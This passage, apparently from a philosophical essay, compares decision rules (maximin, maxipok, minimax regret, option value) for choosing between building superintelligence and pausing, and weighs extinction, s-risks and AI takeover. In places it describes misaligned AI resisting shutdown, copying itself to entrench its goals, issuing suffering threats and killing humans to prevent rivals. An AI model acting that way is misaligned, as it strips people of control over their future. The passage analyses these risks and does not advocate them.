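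Maxipok gives no weight to the ten points lost to delay, which decided the choice under minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule, and this can also be a fault. Suppose the probabilities are 6 per cent for A and B together, 90 per cent for C and 4 per cent for D. Maxipok favours a Coordinated pause, because it carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and Build carries 6 per cent. But the expected value on the table's scale is 94 for Build and 86.4 for the pause, since in C the pause loses ten points without preventing a catastrophe. Maxipok depends on the assumption that reducing risk has absolute priority, so that even a small reduction outweighs any such loss.

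### Looking for an option that is good enough

Robust satisficing is a rule for choosing an option that is good enough rather than the best. The chooser decides what counts as good enough, then looks for the option that meets this standard across the widest range of states. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined it as a rule for long-term policy, where people often can't agree on probabilities.

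If 80 is good enough, a Coordinated pause meets the standard in A, B and C, Build meets it in C and D, and a Unilateral pause meets it only in A. The Coordinated pause wins, as it does at any standard above 0 and up to 90. If only a value above 90 is good enough, both pauses fail everywhere and Build wins. The chooser therefore has to defend the standard, but a standard above 90 is hard to justify, because a good and lasting future would fail it for coming late.

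Counting states has the same problem as leximin, because the result depends on how the analyst divides them. If D is split into three kinds of disaster, Build is good enough in four states and a Coordinated pause in three. Weighting each state by its probability fixes this. The Coordinated pause then wins when $P(A)+P(B)+P(C)$ is greater than $P(C)+P(D)$, the same condition as under maxipok. The two rules agree in this table for any standard of "good enough" between catastrophe and late success.

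### The rules compared

The choices below assume the original values, with every catastrophe at 0, and no randomizing between options. Expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability, is included for comparison.

| Rule | Choice in the table | What the chooser needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | All three tie | The possible states and a ranking of outcomes |
| Leximin | Coordinated pause, but Build if D counts as two states | The same, and a reason for counting states one way |
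| Minimax regret | Build | How far apart the outcomes are, the possible states and every available option |
| Hurwicz's rule | Build, unless fully pessimistic | How far apart the best and worst outcomes are, and how much weight to give each |
| Maxipok | Coordinated pause if $P(D)<P(A)+P(B)$ | Which outcomes are catastrophes, and which option is least likely to lead to one |
| Robust satisficing | Coordinated pause if 90 is good enough | What counts as good enough, and how to count or weigh the states |
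| Expected value | Coordinated pause if $90[P(A)+P(B)]>10P(C)+100P(D)$ | How far apart the outcomes are, and the probabilities |

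## Ranking catastrophes by severity and by whether they can be undone

Maximin ranks the three options equally because every catastrophe is valued at 0. It could rank them differently if the chooser could judge one catastrophe worse than another. People usually make that judgment because more is lost or because the loss is harder to undo.

### Scope, severity and four kinds of existential catastrophe

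In his 2013 paper, Bostrom sorts harms by scope and severity. The scope of a harm can be one person, a region or group, most people alive, many generations, or nearly all future generations. In severity, a harm is imperceptible if hardly anyone notices it, endurable if it does real damage without ruining lives, and crushing if it kills people or drastically and permanently lowers their quality of life. An existential catastrophe is crushing and affects nearly all future generations.

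These scales separate existential catastrophes from lesser ones, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. They don't rank existential catastrophes against each other, because all of them are crushing and have the widest scope. (Bostrom leaves room for a "hellish" grade above "crushing", which would cover futures full of suffering.)

He also divides existential catastrophes into four classes, defined in terms of technological maturity. This is the point at which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable level.

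- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

A pandemic in state D would count as extinction. A takeover by an AI that builds an advanced but worthless civilisation would be a flawed realisation, and a pause that nobody ever lifts could be permanent stagnation. These classes describe how humanity loses its future but don't specify how much it loses. Permanent stagnation, for example, could mean ten thousand years of peaceful farming or of famine.

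### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to think the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war was larger than the gap between the two wars. He thought the gap between the two wars was much larger.

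Parfit claims that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. This is true only if more than deaths count. In a world of eight billion people, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills another 80 million. But the total war also prevents all future lives. Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be at least $10^{16}$ of these, more than a million for every person now alive.

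Total utilitarianism adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so it supports Parfit's answer if future lives would be good. Views that value science, art or moral progress for their own sake also support it, since extinction would end all three. Views that count only harm to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, reject it because someone who is never born isn't harmed. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also mentions theories on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes.

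Even a total utilitarian has to assume that the survivors would probably rebuild. Let $P$ be the value of the lives of people now alive, $N$ the value of all future lives, and $\rho$ the chance that survivors of the 99 per cent war rebuild. If the future is lost when they don't, peace is worth $P+N$, the 99 per cent war is worth $0.01P+\rho N$ on average, and extinction is worth 0. The gap between the two wars is larger when

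$$\rho>\frac12+0.49\,\frac{P}{N}.$$

When $N$ is enormous, Parfit's answer is right if the chance of rebuilding is even slightly over half. If the chance is 30 per cent, a war that kills 99 per cent of people destroys most of the expected future, so the gap between peace and that war is larger than the gap between that war and one that kills everyone.

This dispute makes no difference under maximin, because both sides rank the three outcomes in the same order. It does matter under expected value. Suppose the choice is between a war that is certain to kill 99 per cent of people and a coin toss between peace and extinction. Under maximin, both sides should choose the war. Under expected value, someone who agrees with Parfit should also choose the war, but someone who thinks the gap between peace and the war is larger should toss the coin.

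### What people judge when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was larger. The researchers counted those who chose the gap between the two catastrophes as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

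Other participants saw one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences. In the fourth, they were told that the future would be very long and happy unless everyone died. The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The last two groups saw only the basic version and the one with the happy future.

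| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures cover only people who gave the expected ranking, and show the share of them who found extinction uniquely bad. The American result for sterilisation is close enough to the result for the basic version that the difference might be due to chance.

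Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra result fits this, since people presumably feel less strongly for zebras. But the low figures may also reflect doubt about whether the survivors would recover. Participants read nothing about recovery in the basic version, while those given the reminder read that it is possible and those given the happy-future version read that it happens. Someone who doubts that survivors would rebuild can value future generations highly and still think the gap between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe is larger.

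In the newer surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in the United States and China said that extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, so people do care about more than immediate deaths when asked for reasons. The priority they give to preventing extinction depends on the question. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that it should be society's highest priority, but another American sample, asked to rank eight issues, put extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, education, and law and order.

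Opinions this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for ranking catastrophes, even for someone who thinks the public should decide.

### Futures between worthless and near-best

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects three arguments for Dichotomy, the claim that every future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If Dichotomy were true, it would be reasonable to treat all existential catastrophes as equal.

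One argument is that any good enough society will keep improving until it is close to the best. One reply is that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments that would change his mind.

Value may have an upper limit that most futures in which humanity survives would almost reach. But badness doesn't seem to have a limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

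The remaining argument is that the best way to use resources is so much better than any other that futures without it are nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are unsure whether this is true, but point out that different groups might divide the resources. If a group that uses them in the best way controls a third of them, the future could have about a third of the greatest possible value. This is their most persuasive reply, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the best use is.

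They show what is at stake with an example. Suppose that terrorists with bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without that government is worth 100, the government's effect on expected value is

$$(1-0.99)\cdot100+1\cdot(95-100)=-4.$$

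The gain from preventing extinction is 1, and the loss from a worse future is 5. The world government is still the right choice under maxipok, because it maximises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

The same problem arises among catastrophes. If losing "most" of humanity's good prospects means losing more than half, futures worth 49 and 1 out of 100 are both catastrophes. A worst case of 49 is far better than a worst case of 1, but if the table lists both as 0, maximin treats options with these worst cases as tied.

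If Dichotomy is true, scoring every catastrophe as 0 is nearly accurate, because the differences between them are tiny. Someone using maximin would still choose by those differences if the scores included them. Followers of maximin therefore need a detailed ranking of catastrophes either way, but the differences are likely to deserve that much influence only if MacAskill and Assadi are right to reject Dichotomy.

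### Three meanings of "irreversible"

A loss can be irreversible in several senses:

- **Nothing can restore it.** Nobody can bring back the dead.
- **Restoring it is possible but very costly.** A cleared forest may grow back and look much the same, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for economists, points out, though its ecology will differ.
- **It closes off later choices.** If people clear a forest today, nobody can decide in ten years' time to preserve it.

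Existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, so they can't be ranked by whether the loss can be restored. That test helps only when people are unsure whether a loss would last. Extinction certainly would, while a tyranny that looks permanent might fall after a thousand years. This chance of escape is a reason to think tyranny less bad than extinction, and the physicist Arthur Compton ranked Nazi rule as the lesser evil. Under maximin, though, the chance doesn't count if a tyranny that never falls is one of the possible outcomes.

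Losing later choices matters in a different way, because it can be a reason to wait even when no one yet knows which outcome is worse.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this argument in 1974. Fisher (1997) restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using two periods and a choice between preserving land and developing it. Development is irreversible, and people learn what the land is worth before the second period begins.

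Suppose the land is a forest that could become a farm, with these invented values.

| Use of the land | First period | Second period, forest proves valuable | Second period, forest proves ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Farm | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Forest | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The forest is equally likely to prove valuable or ordinary. Clearing it now is worth $20+60=80$. Deciding now to keep it forever is worth $10+55=65$ on average. Someone who compares only these two options will clear the forest.

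But they could keep the forest for one period, find out what it is worth, and clear it only if it proves ordinary. This is worth

$$10+\tfrac12\cdot100+\tfrac12\cdot60=90,$$

which is better than clearing it now. With the information, the second period is worth 80 on average. Without it, the best use of the land in that period is the farm, worth 60. The difference of 20 is the option value. Waiting also costs 10 in the first period, because the forest brings in less than a farm would, so the net gain is 10.

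Fisher shows that option value is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. It is zero if people learn nothing that could change their decision, and even when it is positive, the losses from waiting may be larger. The OECD reports that in a study of Costa Rican forests, option value mattered much less than accurate ordinary estimates of the forests' value.

Sunstein applies this argument to regulation. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he thinks they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. He also warns that precautions can have irreversible costs of their own.

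A follower of maximin can't use this argument in the same way. Clearing the forest guarantees 80, while waiting could bring as little as 70 if the forest proves ordinary. Maximin therefore recommends clearing it, although waiting is better on average. Minimax regret recommends waiting, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 30 for clearing now. Under maximin, irreversibility counts only if it makes the worst case worse.

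### Lifting a pause and recalling a superintelligence

A government can lift a pause, but probably nobody could recall a superintelligence. A misaligned system might stop people from switching it off. Even a system that people control could make the results of its first task very hard to reverse. MacAskill and Assadi describe how an AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups and checking that its goals haven't changed.

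To see what waiting could be worth, suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a coordinated pause would reveal whether the launch would fail but wouldn't make it safer. Success now is worth 100, success after the pause is worth 90, and a future without superintelligence is worth 60.

Launching now is worth 80 on average. Pausing and then launching regardless is worth 72. Pausing and launching only if the system is safe is worth

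$$0.8\cdot90+0.2\cdot60=84.$$

So the pause can be worthwhile even if safety research never fixes the problem, as long as people act on what they learn. If the chance of extinction from other causes during the pause is $c$, pausing is still the better choice when $84(1-c)>80$, that is, when $c$ is below about 4.8 per cent. At the invented background risk of 0.1 per cent a year used earlier, the answer would have to come within 48 years.

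The argument is much weaker for a Unilateral pause, because in states B and C it leaves the irreversible decision to a rival.

### What a pause can make irreversible

Defenders of building reply that a pause has permanent effects too. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and some of the warming that would happen without the cuts is irreversible.

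A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead irreversibly. Even if it could catch up later at great expense, a rival may have built the first superintelligence by then, and the developer would no longer have the choice that its lead gave it.

Deaths during a pause are also irreversible, but so are most losses in ordinary life and any deaths that a failed launch would cause. Irreversibility alone can't show that deaths during a pause outweigh extinction, so the comparison has to rest on how many people die and what else is lost.

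The most serious of the three is the enforcement regime that Bostrom fears could turn totalitarian, because it could itself be an existential catastrophe if it became entrenched. MacAskill and Assadi list a permanent world government among the things that could become locked in. They also suggest that international agreements on AI could postpone irreversible decisions, so an agreement could keep choices open or close them off, depending on how governments design it.

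One proposed remedy is to include a clause in major treaties that requires governments to reauthorise them. This would make it harder for a pause to become permanent by default, but if reauthorisation had to be unanimous, one reluctant government could end the agreement too early. Allowing a majority to renew it would reduce that danger but make it harder to end a bad agreement.

A short, limited agreement is much easier to end than a superintelligence, so building and pausing are not equally irreversible on the strength of these replies. The replies do show that pausing has this advantage only if people can lift the pause, and that the advantage shrinks as enforcement becomes stronger and harder to remove.

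### When two catastrophes cannot be ranked

There may be no correct ranking of these catastrophes. Extinction ends every human life, while a lasting takeover might leave people alive without any control over their future. Someone could think neither is worse and still deny that they are equally bad.

A small change can show whether takeover and extinction are equally bad or incomparable. Suppose the AI treats the humans who survive a takeover slightly better. If the two catastrophes had been equally bad, takeover would now be better than extinction, so if the chooser still can't say which is worse, they are incomparable.

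| Option | A | B | C | D | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | takeover | takeover | 100 | 100 | takeover |
| Unilateral pause | 90 | takeover | takeover | extinction | takeover, extinction |
| Coordinated pause | 90 | 90 | 90 | extinction | extinction |

A unilateral pause no longer has a single worst case, so maximin needs a slight extension. Under the extended rule, option A is at least as good as option B if every outcome of A is at least as good as some outcome of B. When the chooser can rank all outcomes, this rule gives the same answer as comparing worst cases.

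By this test, Build and a Coordinated pause each rank above a Unilateral pause, because each risks only one of the catastrophes and a Unilateral pause risks both. Maximin therefore excludes the Unilateral pause but gives no way to choose between the other two, because they can't be ranked against each other. Leximin doesn't help, since it breaks ties and these two options aren't tied.

Simply picking either of the remaining options can also go wrong. A chooser might switch from Build to a Coordinated pause, and later switch back to a version of Build in which takeover would be slightly worse. Each switch looks permissible, but the chooser ends up with something worse than the original option. To avoid this, they have to remember which options they already turned down.

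Disagreement between moral theories can produce the same difficulty. Suppose someone gives equal weight to total utilitarianism and a theory that counts only people now alive, and wants to know how bad Parfit's 99 per cent war is. If both theories place extinction 100 units below peace, the war is about 99 units worse than peace on the theory that counts only the living, and almost no worse on the total view, provided the survivors rebuild. The average is about 50. If the theories instead assign the same value to saving one life today, the stakes on the total view are more than a million times larger, so that view determines the result of almost every comparison involving extinction. MacAskill and Assadi report no consensus on how to compare values across theories, or on whether such comparisons are meaningful.

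Sometimes the chooser needs only a rough range for the value of takeover, $t$, with extinction set at 0. If the range runs from −60 to −20, both maximin and minimax regret favour a Coordinated pause. If it runs from −5 to 30, maximin doesn't settle the choice, but minimax regret favours Build throughout. If it runs from −30 to 30, neither rule settles the choice between Build and a Coordinated pause until the chooser narrows the range.

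## Outcomes worse than extinction

A value of $t$ far below 0 makes sense only if some futures are worse than no future. Many people accept a similar claim about a single life. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered being bedridden, incontinent or dependent on a feeding tube worse than death. Sotala and Gloor argue that a whole civilisation could also meet a fate worse than death.

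A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. If a mostly happy life has a value of +1, never existing 0 and a mostly unhappy life −1, then a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones has a total value below 0. By this measure, it would have been better if nobody had lived.

Not every s-risk is worse than extinction. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor imagine a future with $10^{35}$ happy individuals and $10^{25}$ unhappy ones. The suffering is astronomical, but there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. Whether an empty world would be better depends on one's moral view.

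### Which moral views rank a future below an empty world

Let $H$ be all the happiness in a future, $S$ all the suffering, and $k$ the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. The future is worse than an empty world when

$$kS>H.$$

A classical utilitarian sets $k$ at 1, so an empty world is better only if suffering outweighs happiness over the whole future. Others set it higher, giving suffering extra weight. If everyone in Althaus and Gloor's example feels equally strongly, an empty world is better only if $k$ exceeds ten billion.

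On some views, no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. If the unhappy minds in the example are in torment, that future is worse than an empty world on these views, however large $H$ is. The futures worth 90 and 100 in the table might also have negative value, because a civilisation spread across many stars would probably contain some torment.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a further view, the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating a happy life is at best neutral. On this view, new happy lives can't make up for new miserable ones. Someone who holds it can still think extinction would be very bad, because it would kill people who are already alive.

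On some person-affecting views, an empty world is not a meaningful baseline, because one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and an empty world contains nobody who could be better off. People alive today can still ask whether they would rather die than live under a cruel AI, but these views offer no such comparison for a digital mind that would otherwise never exist. Rights-based theories don't need this baseline either, because under them tormenting a mind can be wrong as a violation of its rights, however that future ranks against an empty world.

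### How such a future could come about

Suffering on this scale is arguably possible only with advanced technology, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of some other aim, intentional suffering, and natural suffering, such as that of wild animals on other planets. He finds natural suffering the least worrying. Four routes to such suffering matter most for the choice between building and pausing. Nobody has data on them, so the entries below are inferences from how each would work.

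| Route | Does it need advanced AI? | Haste | Several competing builders | A long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering digital minds | Yes, or a similar technology such as brain emulation | Likelier | Likelier | Less likely if people use the time to protect such minds |
| Threats and conflict between AI systems | Yes | Likelier | Much likelier | Likelier if more builders catch up, less likely if they agree on standards |
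| Permanent cruelty or tyranny | Not for the cruelty, but probably for its scale and permanence | Likelier | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI that almost shares human values | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | May become likelier before it becomes less likely |

An AI that is indifferent to suffering could still create minds that suffer. It might build vast numbers of worker systems and make them feel pain if that proved an efficient way to control them, as it did in the evolution of animals. Sotala and Gloor mention a psychological theory on which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones help an individual build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have much more use for the negative ones. An AI might also simulate people or animals in enough detail that they suffer.

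If the people in control of AI cared only about humans, they could also cause digital minds to suffer. Farming already kills about 70 billion land animals a year, often after miserable lives, because this is a cheap way to produce meat. Competition would add to the pressure to mistreat digital workers if unhappy ones were more productive than happy ones, a possibility Bostrom has raised. All of this assumes that digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

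Conflict between AIs could lead to deliberate suffering. If one AI cares about suffering and another doesn't, the indifferent one can threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way. Both would prefer a settlement, but they might fail to reach one, just as people sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off. DiGiovanni notes that laboratories working independently might produce AIs with incompatible standards for bargaining and too little ability to check each other's intentions. Designing an AI to switch to reducing suffering if its main goal fails is meant as a safety measure, but it could backfire because such an AI would be an attractive target for these threats.

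AI could let a cruel ruler stay in power indefinitely and create far more victims than would be possible without it. DiGiovanni cites evidence that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to occur together, so people who enjoy causing suffering may also be unusually good at gaining power. Solving the technical problem of alignment doesn't help if the AI obeys such a person. Having more builders increases the chance that one of them is cruel, but makes it harder for any one of them to control everything. A long pause would give institutions time to develop checks on power, unless the regime enforcing the pause became tyrannical itself.

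The remaining route is a near miss, in which an AI learns almost everything people value but goes wrong in one respect. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a badly misaligned AI is unlikely to seek it. But an AI with detailed information about what people value could also work out what they would hate most. DiGiovanni gives a harmless example from OpenAI. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible.

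Haste makes such bugs more likely, but a hasty builder may also never produce an AI with values close to human ones. Safety research during a pause could therefore increase the risk of a near miss at first, and reduce it only once alignment became very reliable. Sotala and Gloor report Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid this risk by never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not make it pursue the worst futures.

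### The worst case moves below extinction

Suppose that misaligned AI in states A, B and C creates a future worth −1,000. Build can lead to that future, and a Unilateral pause can lead to it through rivals. Maximin then favours a Coordinated pause, as it does for any negative $t$, because the worst case under a Coordinated pause is still extinction.

That result assumes that AI built after a Coordinated pause always goes well. But the pause will probably end, and the AI that follows could be a near miss. In the table below, state F is a world in which hastily built AI would be so badly misaligned that it killed everyone, while AI built after years of safety work would almost share human values and fill the future with suffering.

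| Option | A | B | C | D | F | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Unilateral pause | 90 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Coordinated pause | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

All three options tie again. A coordinated pause avoids futures full of AI-created suffering only while it lasts. A permanent pause would prevent the outcomes that require advanced AI, but it would leave the danger of a permanent tyranny and give up any help that a well-designed superintelligence could provide in preventing suffering.

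If physics and technology set the limit on how much suffering is possible, that limit is probably about the same whoever builds the AI and whenever they build it. Comparing the worst possible futures would then probably not break the tie between building and pausing.

Bostrom claims that a follower of maximin should party as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so a follower of maximin should instead try to avoid the worst suffering, which may not differ much from following maxipok. This reply works only for actions that rule out such suffering completely, because maximin, unlike maxipok, doesn't favor an action for making it less likely. When every option could lead to such suffering, the choice has to depend on which option makes it least likely.

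### Would a pause make these futures less likely?

People who give priority to preventing suffering disagree about whether to pause. One argument for a pause is that racing is dangerous. DiGiovanni expects developers in a race to neglect precautions against improbable disasters, because these do little for a system's ordinary performance. Sotala and Gloor thought that alignment research and fewer arms races would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering, and a coordinated pause could help with both.

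Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, objects to the assumption that the future will be good if humans keep control of AI and bad if they lose it, because humans could also create enormous suffering. He cites Brian Tomasik, an early writer on these risks, who gives only a 52 per cent probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. If that is right, giving humans more time to secure control is little better than a coin toss for someone who cares only about suffering. But the figure doesn't account for how much suffering human control would prevent or add. Control would still be well worth having if it prevented a great deal when it helped and added only a little when it did harm.

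Some supporters of a pause reply that AI would cause suffering on a larger scale than humans could, because a superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity. That is a weak reply to Vinding, since humans who controlled a superintelligence could use its power.

Vinding thinks most realistic pauses are unlikely to be clearly beneficial, and that people who want to reduce suffering can do more by working on the worst risks directly, though he doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause. His argument is a good reason for a campaigner to spend time on something else. It is less relevant to a government choosing between building and pausing, because the government can fund research on those risks either way.

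DiGiovanni thinks alignment research is unlikely to reduce these risks reliably, because aligned AI might share most people's indifference to digital minds, obey a cruel ruler or turn out to be a near miss, with goals slightly different from those intended. The research would still make some of these outcomes less likely. If the government would pause mainly to gain time for that research, the same doubt applies to the pause.

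Some also worry that a pause would increase the number of groups competing to build advanced AI. While the leaders wait, other groups can master existing methods and build data centres and power stations. More of them would be ready to train advanced AI when the pause ended, and their separately trained systems might come into conflict. Supporters of a pause answer that a proper one would make the research itself taboo and would end only with a worldwide consensus.

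Which side is right depends on the terms of the pause. A ban on only the largest training runs would let followers catch up, while limits on chips and research would hold them back too. The worry is strongest for a Unilateral pause, where nothing restrains the followers. It also holds only if racing would leave fewer builders, which is far from certain when the leading American companies are only a few months apart. A Coordinated pause could reduce the danger of conflict if the builders used it to agree on how their systems should bargain, or to build one system together.

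### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and thinks that together they might account for only a small part of the danger. A natural objection is that governments shouldn't base policy on guesses about digital minds and galactic tyrants.

The Center on Long-Term Risk article answers that there are many routes and only one has to happen. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one would be

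$$1-0.995^{10}\approx4.9\%.$$

But the routes are not independent. For example, if digital minds can't suffer, several of the routes are impossible. In the extreme case, where all ten would happen in exactly the same circumstances, the total is only 0.5 per cent. Althaus and Gloor also acknowledge that AI could create happy minds by accident, which matters to anyone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering.

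DiGiovanni accepts that the worst of these futures seem much less likely than extinction, since hardly anyone wants them and there is no direct evidence for them. The best precedent is factory farming, which shows that people can cause suffering on a huge scale through indifference, without wanting it, but doesn't show that the suffering will become astronomical.

How much the objection matters depends on the decision rule. Under expected value, a 1 per cent chance of a future worth −1,000 instead of 0 lowers an option's value by ten points, the same amount that delay takes off the value of success. A one-in-a-million chance lowers it by a thousandth of a point. Under maximin, both chances count equally once the chooser includes the outcome, so a speculative scenario can determine the choice.

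### Maximin and certain extinction

Suppose one option is certain to end all sentient life painlessly, which is worth 0. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a future worth −1,000 and otherwise leads to one worth 100. The second option has an expected value of almost 100, but maximin selects extinction. Maximin would also select extinction in the table with state F, where every other option has a worst case of −1,000.

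A defender of maximin could reply that nobody can guarantee extinction. Some people might survive an attempt, or another species might evolve and build AI millions of years later, so the attempt would also have a terrible worst case. But this reply depends on the lack of reliable weapons, and maximin would still recommend extinction to anyone who had them.

A better reply is that killing everyone would be wrong whatever the consequences. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, distinguishes the process of extinction from the state of being extinct. He thinks a lifeless planet is no disaster, but the deaths of billions of people would be billions of personal disasters. A follower of maximin could accept a ban on killing and apply the rule only to the remaining options. They would then be barred from causing extinction but could still welcome it. If an asteroid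 were about to end all life on Earth, deflecting it would allow a future that might be worse than extinction, so maximin would favour letting it hit.

Knutsson also gives a reason to take small risks of extreme suffering more seriously than an expected-value calculation would justify. It can be right to put pedestrians at risk by driving a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but it would be wrong to do so only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He similarly finds it especially hard to justify risking extreme suffering for the sake of new happy lives. The people who suffered in a bad future would probably not be those who would have enjoyed a good one, and none of them would have agreed to the risk.

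This argument applies only partly to AI, because using AI to cure diseases would relieve suffering as well as add happiness. It also doesn't imply that extinction would be the right choice. Knutsson advises that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Althaus and Gloor want people who prioritize reducing suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive.

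A person can give suffering much more weight and still favor deflecting the asteroid. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as before, the future worth −1,000 becomes worth −1,000,000. A one-in-a-million chance of that future lowers the expected value by one point, against a gain of almost 100. On these figures, the case for deflecting the asteroid fails only if suffering counts more than about 100,000 times as much as before, or if avoiding such a future has absolute priority.

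## Whether takeover by misaligned AI is worse than extinction from other causes

Maximin favours a Coordinated pause if takeover is worse than extinction from other causes ($t<0$), and Build if it is less bad ($t>0$). If a takeover filled the future with suffering, $t$ would be far below 0, but the sign of $t$ is much harder to determine for other takeovers.

Human extinction may not leave the universe empty. A pandemic that kills every human leaves the other animals on Earth, and any alien civilisations remain free to use the stars that humanity never reached. A takeover by misaligned AI might wipe out those animals and prevent alien civilisations from using those stars. The comparison therefore depends on what happens after each catastrophe as well as on how many people die in it.

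### Kinds of takeover

Takeovers could differ in whether everyone dies, whether the AI is conscious, and whether it has goals worth achieving. The table below compares the main cases with extinction, assuming that nobody else would have used the resources the AI takes.

| Humans | Is the AI conscious? | The AI's goals | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | Worthless | Equal |
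| Dead | No | Partly valuable | Better, if the AI creates something that matters, such as minds with good lives |
| Dead | Yes | Worthless | Better or worse, depending on whether the AI's own experiences are good or bad |
| Dead | Yes | Partly valuable | Probably better |
| Alive | Either | Either | Better for the survivors, if their lives are worth living |

*Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* reports estimates that Nate Soares made in 2022. He expected a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, with a 90 per cent chance that the universe would then largely lack conscious experience and a 10 per cent chance that the result would be good on balance. If a universe largely without conscious experience is worth 0 and the good result is worth more, takeover is better on average than extinction that leads to such a universe.

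A follower of maximin can't use that average and must instead take $t$ to be the value of the worst takeover on the list. A single realistic kind of takeover that is worse than extinction makes $t$ negative, so showing that $t$ is positive requires showing that every realistic kind is better than extinction.

### Human survivors

A misaligned AI might keep some humans alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to the way people have conserved giant pandas. An AI with the resources of many stars would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. It might still kill everyone, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that competes with it. Destroying the chip factories would prevent that for a while, but stopping people from rebuilding them could mean watching billions of people for thousands of years, which might be more trouble than killing them.

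Survival may also be worth little. An AI that cared only about preserving the species could keep unconscious bodies in sealed containers.

How much a surviving remnant is worth depends on why human survival matters. If it matters because each person's life does, the survival of a million people out of eight billion prevents only one death in 8,000. If the species has value of its own, a small number of survivors may be enough to preserve that value. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that a token population in small communities would preserve whatever is valuable about having humans around. If survival matters because it lets people decide their own future, survivors in the AI's care have lost nearly all of what matters. Unlike the survivors of Parfit's nuclear war, they couldn't rebuild, because the AI's control is lasting.

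### A successor worth having

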